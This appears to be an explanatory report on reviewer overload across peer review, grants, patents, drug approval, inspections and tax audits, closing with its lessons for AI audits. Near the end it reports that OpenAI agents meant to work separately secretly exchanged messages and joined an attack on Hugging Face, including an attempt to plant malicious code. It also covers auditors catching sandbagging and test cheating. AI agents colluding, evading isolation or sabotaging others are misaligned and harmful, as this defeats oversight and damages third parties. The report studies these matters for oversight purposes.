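If publication is worth five times the cost of submitting, authors submit whenever they have at least a 20% chance of acceptance. Reviewers then give each paper a score equal to its quality plus noise, and the journal accepts the highest-scoring papers until it is full.

If reviewers become less accurate, weak papers have a better chance of acceptance and strong papers a worse one, so some authors who would not have submitted before now do. Editors then have to give their best reviewers more papers or recruit less capable reviewers, and reviews become even less accurate.

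The table shows the share of authors who submit when the journal has room for 20% of all papers and authors judge their own work with noise as large as the variation in quality. The shares come from solving the model with values that Bergstrom and Gross use in their illustrations.

| Cost of submitting, relative to the value of publication | Review noise as large as the variation in quality | Review noise twice as large |
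|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 55% | 66% |
| One tenth | 74% | 90% |

Doubling the noise increases the reviewers' load by about a fifth, while halving the cost increases it by more than a third. The effect of cost matters because AI agents push the marginal cost of producing an application towards zero, as Rees said in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*.

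These figures hold noise fixed, so they leave out the cycle. In one version of the model, noise rises with the square root of the load. Halving the submission cost then brings the share of authors who submit to about 77% instead of 74%, so the cycle adds only about three points and most of the increase comes directly from the lower cost. The cycle would be stronger if noise rose more steeply with load. Nobody has measured how steeply it rises, but Huang's results suggest the effect was small at ICLR.

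The model also assumes that authors can judge their chances and that the prospect of review doesn't change how carefully they write. Competition among journals can increase reviewers' workload, because authors send rejected papers elsewhere and each new journal needs its own reviews. But in the model, extra journals also raise the average quality of published papers.

Researchers have observed parts of this cycle, but apparently never the whole. Studies in several fields found that reviewers were declining more invitations, though at least one found otherwise. Bergstrom and Gross think the cycle is unlikely to continue until every author submits every paper, and say peer review has not completely unravelled. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) also describes this kind of feedback as plausible, but finds that the evidence is better for some parts than others.

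### Do people apply more when judgement is noisier?

The idea that noise attracts applications comes from *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* (Adda and Ottaviani, 2023), whose model Bergstrom and Gross adapted. In their model, some uncertainty is necessary to keep people applying. Suppose a funder always supports the best 20% of applicants, judges perfectly, and everyone knows their own rank. The bottom 80% have no chance and don't apply. The funder then supports only 20% of those who remain, so most of them drop out too, and this repeats until nobody applies.

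The number of applications is also more sensitive to noise under a fixed success rate than under a fixed budget. When the budget is fixed, every extra applicant lowers everyone's chances, which discourages others from applying. A fixed rate doesn't have this effect because the number of awards grows with the number of applicants. Machine-learning conferences work more like a fixed rate, since they accept about a quarter of submissions however many arrive.

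Adda and Ottaviani tested the theory on a change in how the ERC divided its budget. Before 2014, the ERC gave fixed shares to the life sciences, the physical sciences and engineering, and the social sciences and humanities. Afterwards it divided the money among all 25 panels in proportion to the applications each received. They measured noise by calculating how often reviewers disagreed in each field, using about 40,000 grades from Norway's research council. Disagreement was highest in cultural studies and history and lowest in mathematics and astronomy.

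After the change, noisier fields gained. A field with noise one standard deviation higher had 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations more applications, measured by money requested. Funding for the social sciences and humanities rose by 60%, while funding for the life sciences fell by 20%.

This supports the theory, but less strongly than 25 panels might suggest. Adda and Ottaviani assume that each field's noise stayed the same, so their estimate compares three broad areas before and after one reform. Anything else that made social scientists apply more often after 2014 could look like an effect of noise, although they found no sign of such a trend beforehand. The noise also came from differences between subjects, so the study can't show that noise from tired reviewers attracts applications in the same way.

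### Are the EU's fellowships now a lottery?

The Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships support early-career researchers. Reviewers score each proposal out of 100, and those below 70 can't win. Bulla and Mikula's *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* reports that the share of proposals below 70 fell from about 20% in earlier years to about 5% in the latest round. Munger adds that the pattern of scores was steady from 2018 to 2024, then changed abruptly in 2025.

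Proposals rose from 10,360 in 2024 to about 17,000 in 2025. On those percentages, the number below the threshold still fell, from about 2,070 to 850. Newcomers from outside the EU can't fully explain the fall, because their good proposals wouldn't reduce the number of weak ones. People who would once have written weak proposals must have written better-looking ones or not applied, or reviewers must have become more generous. Bulla and Mikula argue that AI has improved how proposals are written without improving the science in them.

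The success rate fell from 16.4% to 9.6%, and some proposals that scored 97 points were not funded. A one-point difference could decide somebody's career. High scores alone don't make a competition random, because adding ten points to every proposal would leave the ranking unchanged. Compression does harm when proposals reach the top of the scale, or when the differences between their scores shrink but the random error in reviewers' scoring does not.

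To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose two panels judge the same proposals and their average scores correlate at 0.55, the same correlation as at NeurIPS in 2014.

| | Winners that both panels choose, as a share of each panel's winners |
|---|---|
| 16.4% win | 43% |
| 10% win | 36% |
| 10% win, and visible differences in quality halve | 19% |
| 10% win by lottery | 10% |

The lower success rate makes the result less repeatable even if reviewers are as good as before. If AI help also halves the visible differences between proposals, the correlation between panels falls to 0.23. Two panels would still agree on nearly twice as many winners as two random draws would, so calling the whole competition a lottery is an exaggeration. The term is more accurate for proposals within a point or two of the cutoff.

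The EU could settle the question by sending a random sample of proposals to a second panel, as NeurIPS did. Until then, applicants who believe the result is random have a reason to apply more often, which Munger compares to buying more lottery tickets.

### Did NeurIPS reject papers for lack of space?

In 2025, senior area chairs publicly complained that NeurIPS was rejecting acceptable papers because its venues were too small. Zhong cites posts by two of them, Ahmad Beirami and Atlas Wang, and argues that limited space keeps out many borderline papers.

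The NeurIPS programme chairs disagreed, saying that space had played a "negligible role" compared with scientific merit. In the same account of the year's reviewing, they acknowledged that they had monitored space closely and discussed it with the senior area chairs. But they had accepted 5,290 papers, well below the number the venues could hold.

Space limited the number of acceptances only if the chairs would have accepted more papers with a larger venue. The spare room suggests they would not have, but it doesn't prove it, because the chairs could have set a low target for acceptances early on to be safe.

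A third explanation is that chairs may be aiming to accept about a quarter of submissions, out of habit or to protect the conference's prestige. NeurIPS accepted 25.6% of submissions in 2021 and 24.5% in 2025, when it received more than twice as many. ICML accepted 26.9% in 2025 and 26.6% in 2026, after doubling in size. With a fixed number of places, those rates would have fallen by about half, and with a fixed merit bar they would probably have moved as the mix of papers changed. A senior area chair who had to cut good papers to reach that target could easily have blamed the venue.

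NeurIPS had about 108 submissions for each of its 199 senior area chairs in 2025, up from 80 the year before. Zhong argues that few senior area chairs could read that many papers and their reviews, so they rely on the scores. The programme chairs checked many of the decisions that didn't match the scores, but ran out of time to check them all.

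## What do overloaded regulators let through, and what do they hold up?

Conferences and funders turn down most of what they receive, but many regulators let things through by default. A patent application, a restaurant kitchen or a tax return passes unless an official finds something wrong with it. New drugs are an exception, because a company can't sell one until a regulator approves it.

Regulators also leave better evidence than grantmakers do. They handle thousands of similar cases, and researchers can often find out what happened afterwards, at least to the cases that passed.

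| Case | If no official objects or acts | What a shortage of time tends to add |
|---|---|---|
| Patent application | It waits for an examiner, who must grant it unless there is a reason to refuse | Delay, then invalid patents |
| New drug | It stays off the market | Delay, and possibly hasty approvals near deadlines |
| Restaurant kitchen | It stays open with a clean record | Missed violations |
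| Tax return | It stands as filed | Unpaid tax |

### Patents

US law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements. To refuse it, an examiner must give a reason, for instance that the invention isn't new or is an obvious step from what people already knew. An examiner who can't find a reason in the time allowed must grant the patent.

Patent applicants may wait several years for a decision, but an examiner spends only 19 hours on an average application, according to *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014). In those hours, the examiner reads the application, searches earlier patents and publications, writes any rejection and answers the applicant's arguments.

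The Patent Office bases the hours allotted to each application on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts those hours by 10% to 15%, so an examiner at the top of the scale has about half as long as one near the bottom. Frakes and Wasserman used these cuts to measure the effect of time pressure. They followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications, 68% of which ended in a patent.

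The study compared each examiner with the same person's earlier record, so the results can't simply reflect lenient people winning promotion. Supervisors also assign applications within a field more or less at random, which means senior examiners don't get better ones. The table shows how much an examiner's grant rate rose above its level at grade 7. The last column comes from a version of the analysis that estimates the effect of years of experience separately.

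| Pay grade | Hours for an application on artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate (points) | Rise with experience separated out (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| 13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| 13, with some power to sign off alone | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| 14 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Examiners usually gain experience and promotions together, but in the higher grades some wait much longer than others for the next promotion. Grant rates jumped at each promotion, whereas they would have risen gradually from year to year if experience were making examiners more generous. In the top grade, the rate then fell slightly, by about two percentage points by the fifth or sixth year.

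Less supervision could explain part of the rise, because the last two promotions also let examiners sign off on more of their own work. But the earlier promotions didn't change how much examiners could sign off on, and they account for about 50% to 70% of the rise, depending on the column.

Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications as obvious. Showing that an invention is obvious takes especially long, because the examiner may have to piece together several earlier sources. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that if every examiner had as much time as a grade 7 examiner, the office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, or nearly a fifth.

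It is harder to show that the extra patents were bad. Frakes and Wasserman assumed that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. They also found that when examiners had less time, owners renewed the resulting patents less often and later inventors cited them less. But those patents may still have deserved approval, because a valid patent can be worthless, and any lower bar lets in weaker-than-average patents even if the old bar was too high.

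Some critics doubt that bad patents matter enough to justify more examination. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that owners license or go to court over very few patents, so it is better to leave detailed checks to the courts in those rare cases.

### When a bad patent is expensive

Frakes and Wasserman tested Lemley's argument on drugs, where a bad patent can cost a lot of money. A drug company first patents the active ingredient, then usually adds "secondary" patents on features such as the dose or whether it comes as a capsule or a gel. Makers of cheaper generic copies generally have to wait for those patents to expire or challenge them in court.

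*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020) used the exact dates of promotions and indirect markers of patent validity. After a promotion, the chance that an examiner's secondary patents were valid fell by 10 percentage points. There was no such drop for active ingredients, where examiners can search for earlier chemicals more easily. Validity also rose after 2010, when the patent office gave every examiner two more hours per application. That result is especially useful because it doesn't depend on promotions.

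They estimated that giving examiners 50% more time would cut the share of invalid secondary patents by 10 percentage points. In their simulation, doing so for one year would bring forward generic competition by a total of 18.5 years, or about a year each for nearly 19 drugs. The savings on litigation alone would be at least nearly double the cost of the extra hours. The simulation relies on several estimates from other research, but it is still a strong reply to Lemley for patents that keep drug prices high. It doesn't show that examiners should spend more time on every patent.

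The drop after a promotion lasted less than a year. Examiners may learn to work within the reduced time, in which case a cut does most of its damage early. Frakes and Wasserman suggest instead that examiners keep improving with experience and that each promotion interrupts this progress. If so, examiners would have improved more without the cuts.

### Drugs

Patients wait longer for new drugs when too few people review them. The time to approve a drug fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) attributed about two-thirds of the fall to laws that Congress first passed in 1992, which let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for accepting deadlines for its reviews. Because the fees and deadlines were introduced together, the fall doesn't show how much the deadlines alone achieved.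 Much of it was probably due to extra staff, since the staffing study described earlier found that reviews got shorter as the FDA hired.

The FDA can meet a deadline by either approving or rejecting a drug, but Daniel Carpenter, who had also led the staffing study, suspected that hurried reviewers tend to approve. In 2008 he, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, meaning that they left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most severe.

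The FDA found mistakes in Carpenter's data. He admitted leaving out four or five warnings, and said the agency's own records lacked many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of figures.

| | Approved near a deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Serious safety problems, original study | 14% | 3% |
| Serious safety problems, corrected | 15% | 5% |
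| Number of drugs, corrected | 88 | 226 |

The corrected rates still differ by a factor of three, but they represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If coding errors had put four of the 13 in the wrong group, the true rates would be roughly 11% and 7%, a gap that chance could easily explain.

Using a larger dataset, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that those drugs had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. *Time Enough for Safety*, a reply by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, objected that this analysis contained errors and left out other obvious explanations. With cleaner data and more controls, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the response to the 2008 study, and Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so they were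 defending their own agency. But their objection is plausible, because a difficult drug may both take longer to review and be riskier, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody rushed.

### Approvals before the holidays

Deadlines set by the calendar avoid part of this problem. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that December accounted for 15% of drug approvals in the United States and 21% of those in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, while other months averaged between 7% and 8%. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

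Formal targets can't easily explain this. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, and its reviewers have a set number of days for each application, whatever the month. Cohen and colleagues think that officials want to finish pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs. The US estimate is imprecise and could be close to zero, but the European one is more precise. The excess was larger in years when an unusually high share of approvals fell in December, which is consistent with heavier workloads leading to hastier work.

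The researchers checked several other explanations. December's drugs were no more novel than the rest, which makes it less likely that regulators had saved the hardest cases for last. Controlling for how widely people used a drug in the United States didn't change the result. Companies also didn't seem to time risky applications to come due in December.

Cohen and colleagues offer some reasons why hurried officials might approve drugs rather than reject them. The public can count approvals but can't see the harm that a rejection prevented. Companies and patients protest against rejections at once, but the side effects of a bad approval may take years to appear. The researchers couldn't see the dates of rejections, though, so December may simply have more decisions of both kinds.

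Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed drug reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the EU. To get the lower figure, they take 77 December approvals a year, add 20% to the usual 1,200 adverse event reports per drug, and count 7.6% of the extra reports as deaths. But an adverse event report records only a suspicion that the drug was responsible. They also say the overall effect on welfare is unclear, because hastier reviews may do good if regulators are normally too cautious.

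### The cost of waiting

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster drug reviews after 1992 brought economic gains equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, counting both drug companies' profits and the benefits to patients. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000 years. They called this an extreme upper bound because it attributes every such withdrawal to the laws that sped up reviews and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. Subtracting it from the lowest estimate of the gains still leaves 84,000 years, or about 14,000 if companies' profits are excluded.

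But the upper bound covers only withdrawn drugs. If a hurried reviewer approves too high a dose or misses a dangerous interaction, the drug may stay on sale for decades with a corrected label, and the 56,000 doesn't include the harm from that mistake. The estimate of the gains is also indirect, because Philipson and colleagues calculated it from drug sales and converted the money into years of life.

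Delay probably does more harm than critics of fast approval tend to assume. Databases of adverse effects can record patients harmed by an approved drug, but not those who die waiting for one. An agency that judges itself by its safety reports will therefore overlook the harm its delays cause.

### Inspections late in the day

Food inspectors have to notice a problem, compare it with the rules and write it down. If they do none of this, the restaurant keeps a clean record. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, studied thousands of inspections and found that each additional inspection in an inspector's day led to 3.15% fewer citations. They also found 5.07% fewer citations when an inspection risked running past the inspector's usual finishing time.

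If these effects compound, the fifth inspection of the day produces about 12% fewer citations than the first, or 16% fewer if it might also make the inspector late. Ibanez and Toffel checked whether inspectors left cleaner places until the end of the day, and found that this didn't explain the decline.

Tired restaurant inspectors became more lenient, but a study of eight judges found that they granted parole less often as they decided more cases in a day. Both groups moved towards the outcome that took less effort, which was leaving a violation off the form for the inspectors and leaving a prisoner in prison for the judges. Eight judges are too few to prove much, but the comparison suggests it would be wrong to conclude from the restaurant inspections that tired people are generally lenient.

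Inspectors also cited more violations after visiting a place with many of them. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the published version of the research, estimates that removing the effects of the daily schedule and doubling the effects of the previous visit would reveal 11% more violations. That figure is hard to use as a target because, although removing the schedule effects would make inspections fairer, doubling the effects of the previous visit would make a restaurant's record depend even more on the place inspected before it.

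### Which tax returns get an audit?

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) accepts nearly every tax return without an audit (it audited 0.54% of returns for 2014), so its choice of which returns to check matters a lot. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighbourhoods and checked the method against voter records in North Carolina.

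Much of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants, and it audited them more often than others who had underpaid by similar amounts.

Elzayn and colleagues attribute the higher audit rate for Black claimants largely to the IRS's focus on people who claim too much credit. Its main system for choosing claimants to audit searches for these mistakes, which often involve a child who doesn't meet the rules and are more common among Black claimants. The largest amounts of unpaid tax in the group come from people who hide business income, and they are disproportionately not Black. If the system looked for the most unpaid tax of any kind, it would select Black claimants less often than others.

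The IRS has a financial reason to prefer audits about a child, because it can usually do them by letter, while business accounts need a skilled examiner. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs an average of $369.70 in staff time, compared with $23.09 for other claimants.

Based on the researchers' averages, pursuing all unpaid tax would add about $310 to the cost of each audit and reveal about $4,200 more. An agency that could hire examiners should clearly make the switch. The answer is less obvious with a fixed budget, because a million dollars would pay for roughly 30,000 of the cheaper audits or 2,900 of the more expensive ones, and the cheaper ones could find several times as much in total.

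That calculation probably overstates the return on the cheap audits, because it includes only the staff time spent on each case and assumes that the IRS would collect everything it found. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) used the agency's internal accounts and found that an extra dollar spent on audits raised over $12 from the top tenth of earners and $5 from the bottom half. Audits by mail may also reduce later revenue. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found that people generally reported their taxes more honestly after a face-to-face audit, but sometimes less honestly after one by mail.

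The low cost of some audits explains only part of the racial gap. Elzayn and colleagues simulated a system that targeted all unpaid tax but kept the IRS's current mix of cheap and expensive audits. It selected more Black claimants than a system with no fixed mix, but fewer than the IRS does now. The IRS could therefore narrow the gap without much more staff time.

Politics and prediction errors matter too. Claimants' high audit rate goes back to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration accepted stricter enforcement to protect funding for the credit. Among claimants, the actual racial gap in audit rates was 1.96 percentage points, while a perfectly accurate search for overclaimed credits would have produced a gap of 1.08 points. Some of the difference may come from poor data. The birth records the IRS uses to check claims more often lack the father's name when the person claiming the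 child is Black.

A return that nobody checks stands, but when the IRS audits by letter and the taxpayer doesn't answer, it generally refuses the credit. These unanswered audits are the cheapest of all. Some of the people who don't reply are entitled to the money, and Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. A shortage of examiners can therefore let large underpayments through while taking credits away from some families who qualify.

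### How much of this applies to AI?

In both frontier model audits and patent examination, the default is to let the case through, and finding a reason to object takes skilled work. The patent results suggest that a competent auditor with half the time would report fewer problems. The auditor would probably drop the slowest checks first, such as those that combine several pieces of evidence to show that a model is dangerous.

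Human raters are more like food inspectors because they make many similar judgements in a day. A developer could test for the same decline by having fresh raters repeat a sample of the comparisons from the end of each shift. Incident reports are more like tax returns because an office can choose which to pursue and may prefer those that are easy to check. The IRS already does the kind of random check suggested earlier for rejected proposals. It audited nearly 72,000 returns that it chose largely at random between 2010 and 2014, and Elzayn and colleagues needed those audits to compare the alternatives.

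There are too few frontier models for most of these methods. Carpenter had data on 314 drugs over 13 years, with fairly clear records of which ones had gone wrong, and experts still disagreed about the result. Suppose hurried audits tripled the share of models that later caused serious harm, from 5% to 15%. After 20 releases, the expected number of such models would be three instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as serious harm and whether the model caused it.

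AI models also change faster than the cases most regulators see. The test for whether an invention is obvious changes little over the years, so a patent examiner can learn from thousands of earlier applications. METR's tasks became too easy for the newest models within months. An AI auditor's experience may therefore lose value quickly, and a regulator that waited for 13 years of data would be studying models no longer in use.

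The largest difference is how easily people can correct a mistake. A court can strike down a bad patent, a company can withdraw a drug, and the IRS can collect tax late. Lemley's case for quick patent examinations depends on this, because it postpones careful review until someone disputes a patent. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded, and some of the harms that worry AI safety researchers would be permanent. Reviewers therefore have good reason to spend more hours on a dangerous model before release than Lemley would have examiners spend on a patent.

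Delaying a model that would help doctors or scientists still deprives people of its benefits, and like patients waiting for a drug, those people won't appear in any incident database. Nobody has made an estimate for AI like the one Philipson and colleagues made for drugs, and it would be much harder to do because one model has thousands of uses.

More time would also achieve less for most AI auditors than for patent examiners and drug regulators, who have the legal power to refuse.

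## Can AI reviewers remove the limit?

AI systems can review thousands of papers in a day for less than a dollar per paper. If submissions double, an organiser can run twice as many copies, which is much easier than finding twice as many experts. If the copies judged papers as well as experts, a shortage of reviewers would rarely decide outcomes.

The AAAI conference ran the largest trial so far. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review for the 2026 conference. The reviews took less than 24 hours in total and cost under $1 per paper. One two-hour human review of each paper would have taken about 46,000 hours, or 23 years of full-time work. The system examined each paper in five stages, from its argument to its significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the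 web for earlier work. It then criticised and revised its draft review.

Authors, reviewers and chairs returned 5,834 survey responses, each about one AI or human review. On average, they rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But they thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues, contained more technical errors and gave more unhelpful suggestions. Among reviewers and chairs, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. People chose whether to respond and knew which reviews came from the AI, so the survey is better evidence of how useful the reviews seemed than of how accurate they were.

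In its trial of AI review, AAAI kept all its human reviewers, and the AI gave no scores or recommendations. The trial therefore added a cheap extra review but did not test whether the conference could manage with fewer human reviewers. Only 14% of reviewers and chairs said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

### Are AI reviews as good as human ones?

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to judge reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The researchers split the journals' own reviews and three AI reviews of each paper into 2,960 criticisms. The scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence.

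| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Criticisms that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Each paper's best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Each paper's worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 was the only AI reviewer whose lead over the best human was too large to attribute to chance. Kim and colleagues limited AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. The limit may have helped GPT-5.2, because a reviewer who can make only five points will tend to leave out the trivial ones, although Kim and colleagues thought it made the comparison harder for the AI. The scientists gave full marks 544 times to criticisms from the best human reviewers and 259 times to GPT-5.2's. An author would therefore get more good criticisms from the best human reviewer,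 but also more weak ones.

The AI reviewers did well at work that people skip for lack of time. GPT-5.2 compared one paper's equations with its code and found that readers couldn't tell which version the authors had used. The scientist judging that review was impressed, and said that checking code took too long to do regularly. The AI reviewers did worst at recognising what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, normally keep internal.

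These models are about a year old, and some newer evidence is more favourable. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that the AI reviews usually won, whether an AI or a former journal editor judged them. The editors' judgments are better evidence, since an AI judge may favour the same qualities and miss the same errors as the AI reviewer.

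Useful feedback doesn't guarantee good decisions, though. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers' scores for ICLR submissions had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. In the earlier model of noisy reviews, one human score has a correlation of about 0.54 with quality. If AI and human errors were unrelated, an AI score's correlation with quality would be 0.15/0.54, or about 0.28. If two AI reviewers' scores were related only through quality, their correlation would then be 0.28², or about 0.08, well below the observed 0.49.

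The rest of their agreement may come from making the same errors, or from noticing real strengths and flaws that people overlook. Shared errors probably explain part of it, because Baumann and colleagues found that superficial rewriting raises AI scores without improving the science, as did Gal (2026) in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*.

Giving human reviewers AI help is a more cautious option, but so far it seems to have changed little. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* describes an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly allowed some reviewers limited AI help and banned it for others. Reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer where organisers allowed AI, but scores and decisions barely changed. However, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered a survey admitted using AI anyway, so the experiment may understate AI's effect. NeurIPS (2026)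 designed another experiment to compare unassisted reviews with two kinds of AI help.

### Why ten reviewers can be worth three or four

Two AI reviewers are much more likely than two people to make the same criticism. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point in 21.0% of pairs from two AI reviewers, but in only 3.1% of pairs from two humans (a later part of the paper gives 20.9% and 3.4%). Replacing one human reviewer with an AI would hardly reduce the variety of criticisms, but three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the points that human reviewers made.

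Overlap does no harm when both reviewers are right. The trouble comes when they make the same mistakes, because a second opinion then can't correct the first. Suppose all reviewers are equally accurate and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of r. Averaging n of them leaves (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of a single reviewer's error variance, whereas independent reviewers would leave 1/n. The n reviewers are therefore worth

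n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With ten reviewers and a correlation of 0.21, that is 10/2.89, or about 3.5.

| Number of reviewers | Worth if errors are independent | Worth if r = 0.21 | Worth if r = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Both correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which AI judges chose the better of two answers. The lower figure is for ten judges, made from five small models with two sets of instructions each. The higher figure is for three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so using different companies' models doesn't guarantee independent opinions.

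The accuracy of individual judges matters as well as their independence. The three frontier models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and their majority vote was more accurate than that of a larger panel that included weaker but more independent models. On a second set of questions, about safety, the three averaged 71% and their majority vote scored 68%, so adding judges did not improve accuracy.

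Human reviewers also share errors, but apparently less than AI reviewers do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and estimated that ten people would be worth four to six. When all nine AI judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges with the same accuracy.

### An investigation too large to read

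METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the hack by OpenAI's agents mentioned earlier, which left too much evidence for people to read in full. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a security test on AI agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and thought, many of them millions of tokens long.

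Even if each transcript had only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours to finish them all, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. The team instead used about $400,000 worth of AI, which OpenAI provided free, to search for patterns and pick out passages for people to read.

The team had serious doubts about its AI helpers, calling them "often-unreliable". One left out a large amount of data when making a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The helpers also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and people struggled to check passages without the surrounding context. METR thought that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that a similar investigation would have been impossible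 in six days without AI.

The helpers also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One helper described an agent's attempt to add malicious code to a Hugging Face project without making clear that the agent was being deceptive. The team didn't catch the model lying, but wasn't confident it would have noticed a lie. Using another company's model would have avoided this overlap, though that model might still have made many of the same errors.

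Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled. When the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of the transcripts without misbehaviour, the best ones caught nearly all cheating on scored tasks and about 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contained sandbagging and the rest contained no misbehaviour, such an auditor would flag 80 of the 100, along with 495 of the others. People could then read 575 transcripts instead of 10,000, but they would never see the other 20 that contained sandbagging.

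Hall and Thompson concluded that AI auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for jobs where it is very important to catch nearly every case. Even the estimate can go wrong when misbehaviour is rare. If the false-alarm rate in this example were really 4%, the auditor would flag 476 transcripts. Someone who assumed a 5% rate would expect 500 false alarms and conclude that there was no sandbagging.

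### Can people check AI's safety research?

AI companies also want AI agents to do more of the alignment research itself. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and their AISI colleagues (2026) argue that this could lead people to believe a dangerous model is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive them. Their argument has four premises.

1. Some safety research has no clear test. Nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so researchers use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and have to judge what it implies.
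2. People's judgement on such questions can be systematically wrong. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether". Experiments eventually corrected them, but a company might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake in its safety assessment.
3. AI errors may be harder to notice than human ones. Training on human approval removes the errors that people catch and leaves the ones they miss. Agents can also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, and produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.
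4. The errors may be correlated, because the agents share training data and methods. Ten papers that all suggest a model is safe may depend on the same false assumption.

An invented example shows how much the last premise matters. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing each of ten tests. If the results are independent, its chance of passing all ten is about six in a million. But suppose all ten tests depend on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and the model passes every test if the assumption is false. Its chance of passing all ten then rises to about one in ten.

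The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third depends more on reasoning than on evidence. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of today's AI errors are fairly easy to catch, though METR's trouble with its helpers gives the premise some support. The studies of AI judges support the fourth premise, but they used short questions with known answers, and errors in research may follow a different pattern.

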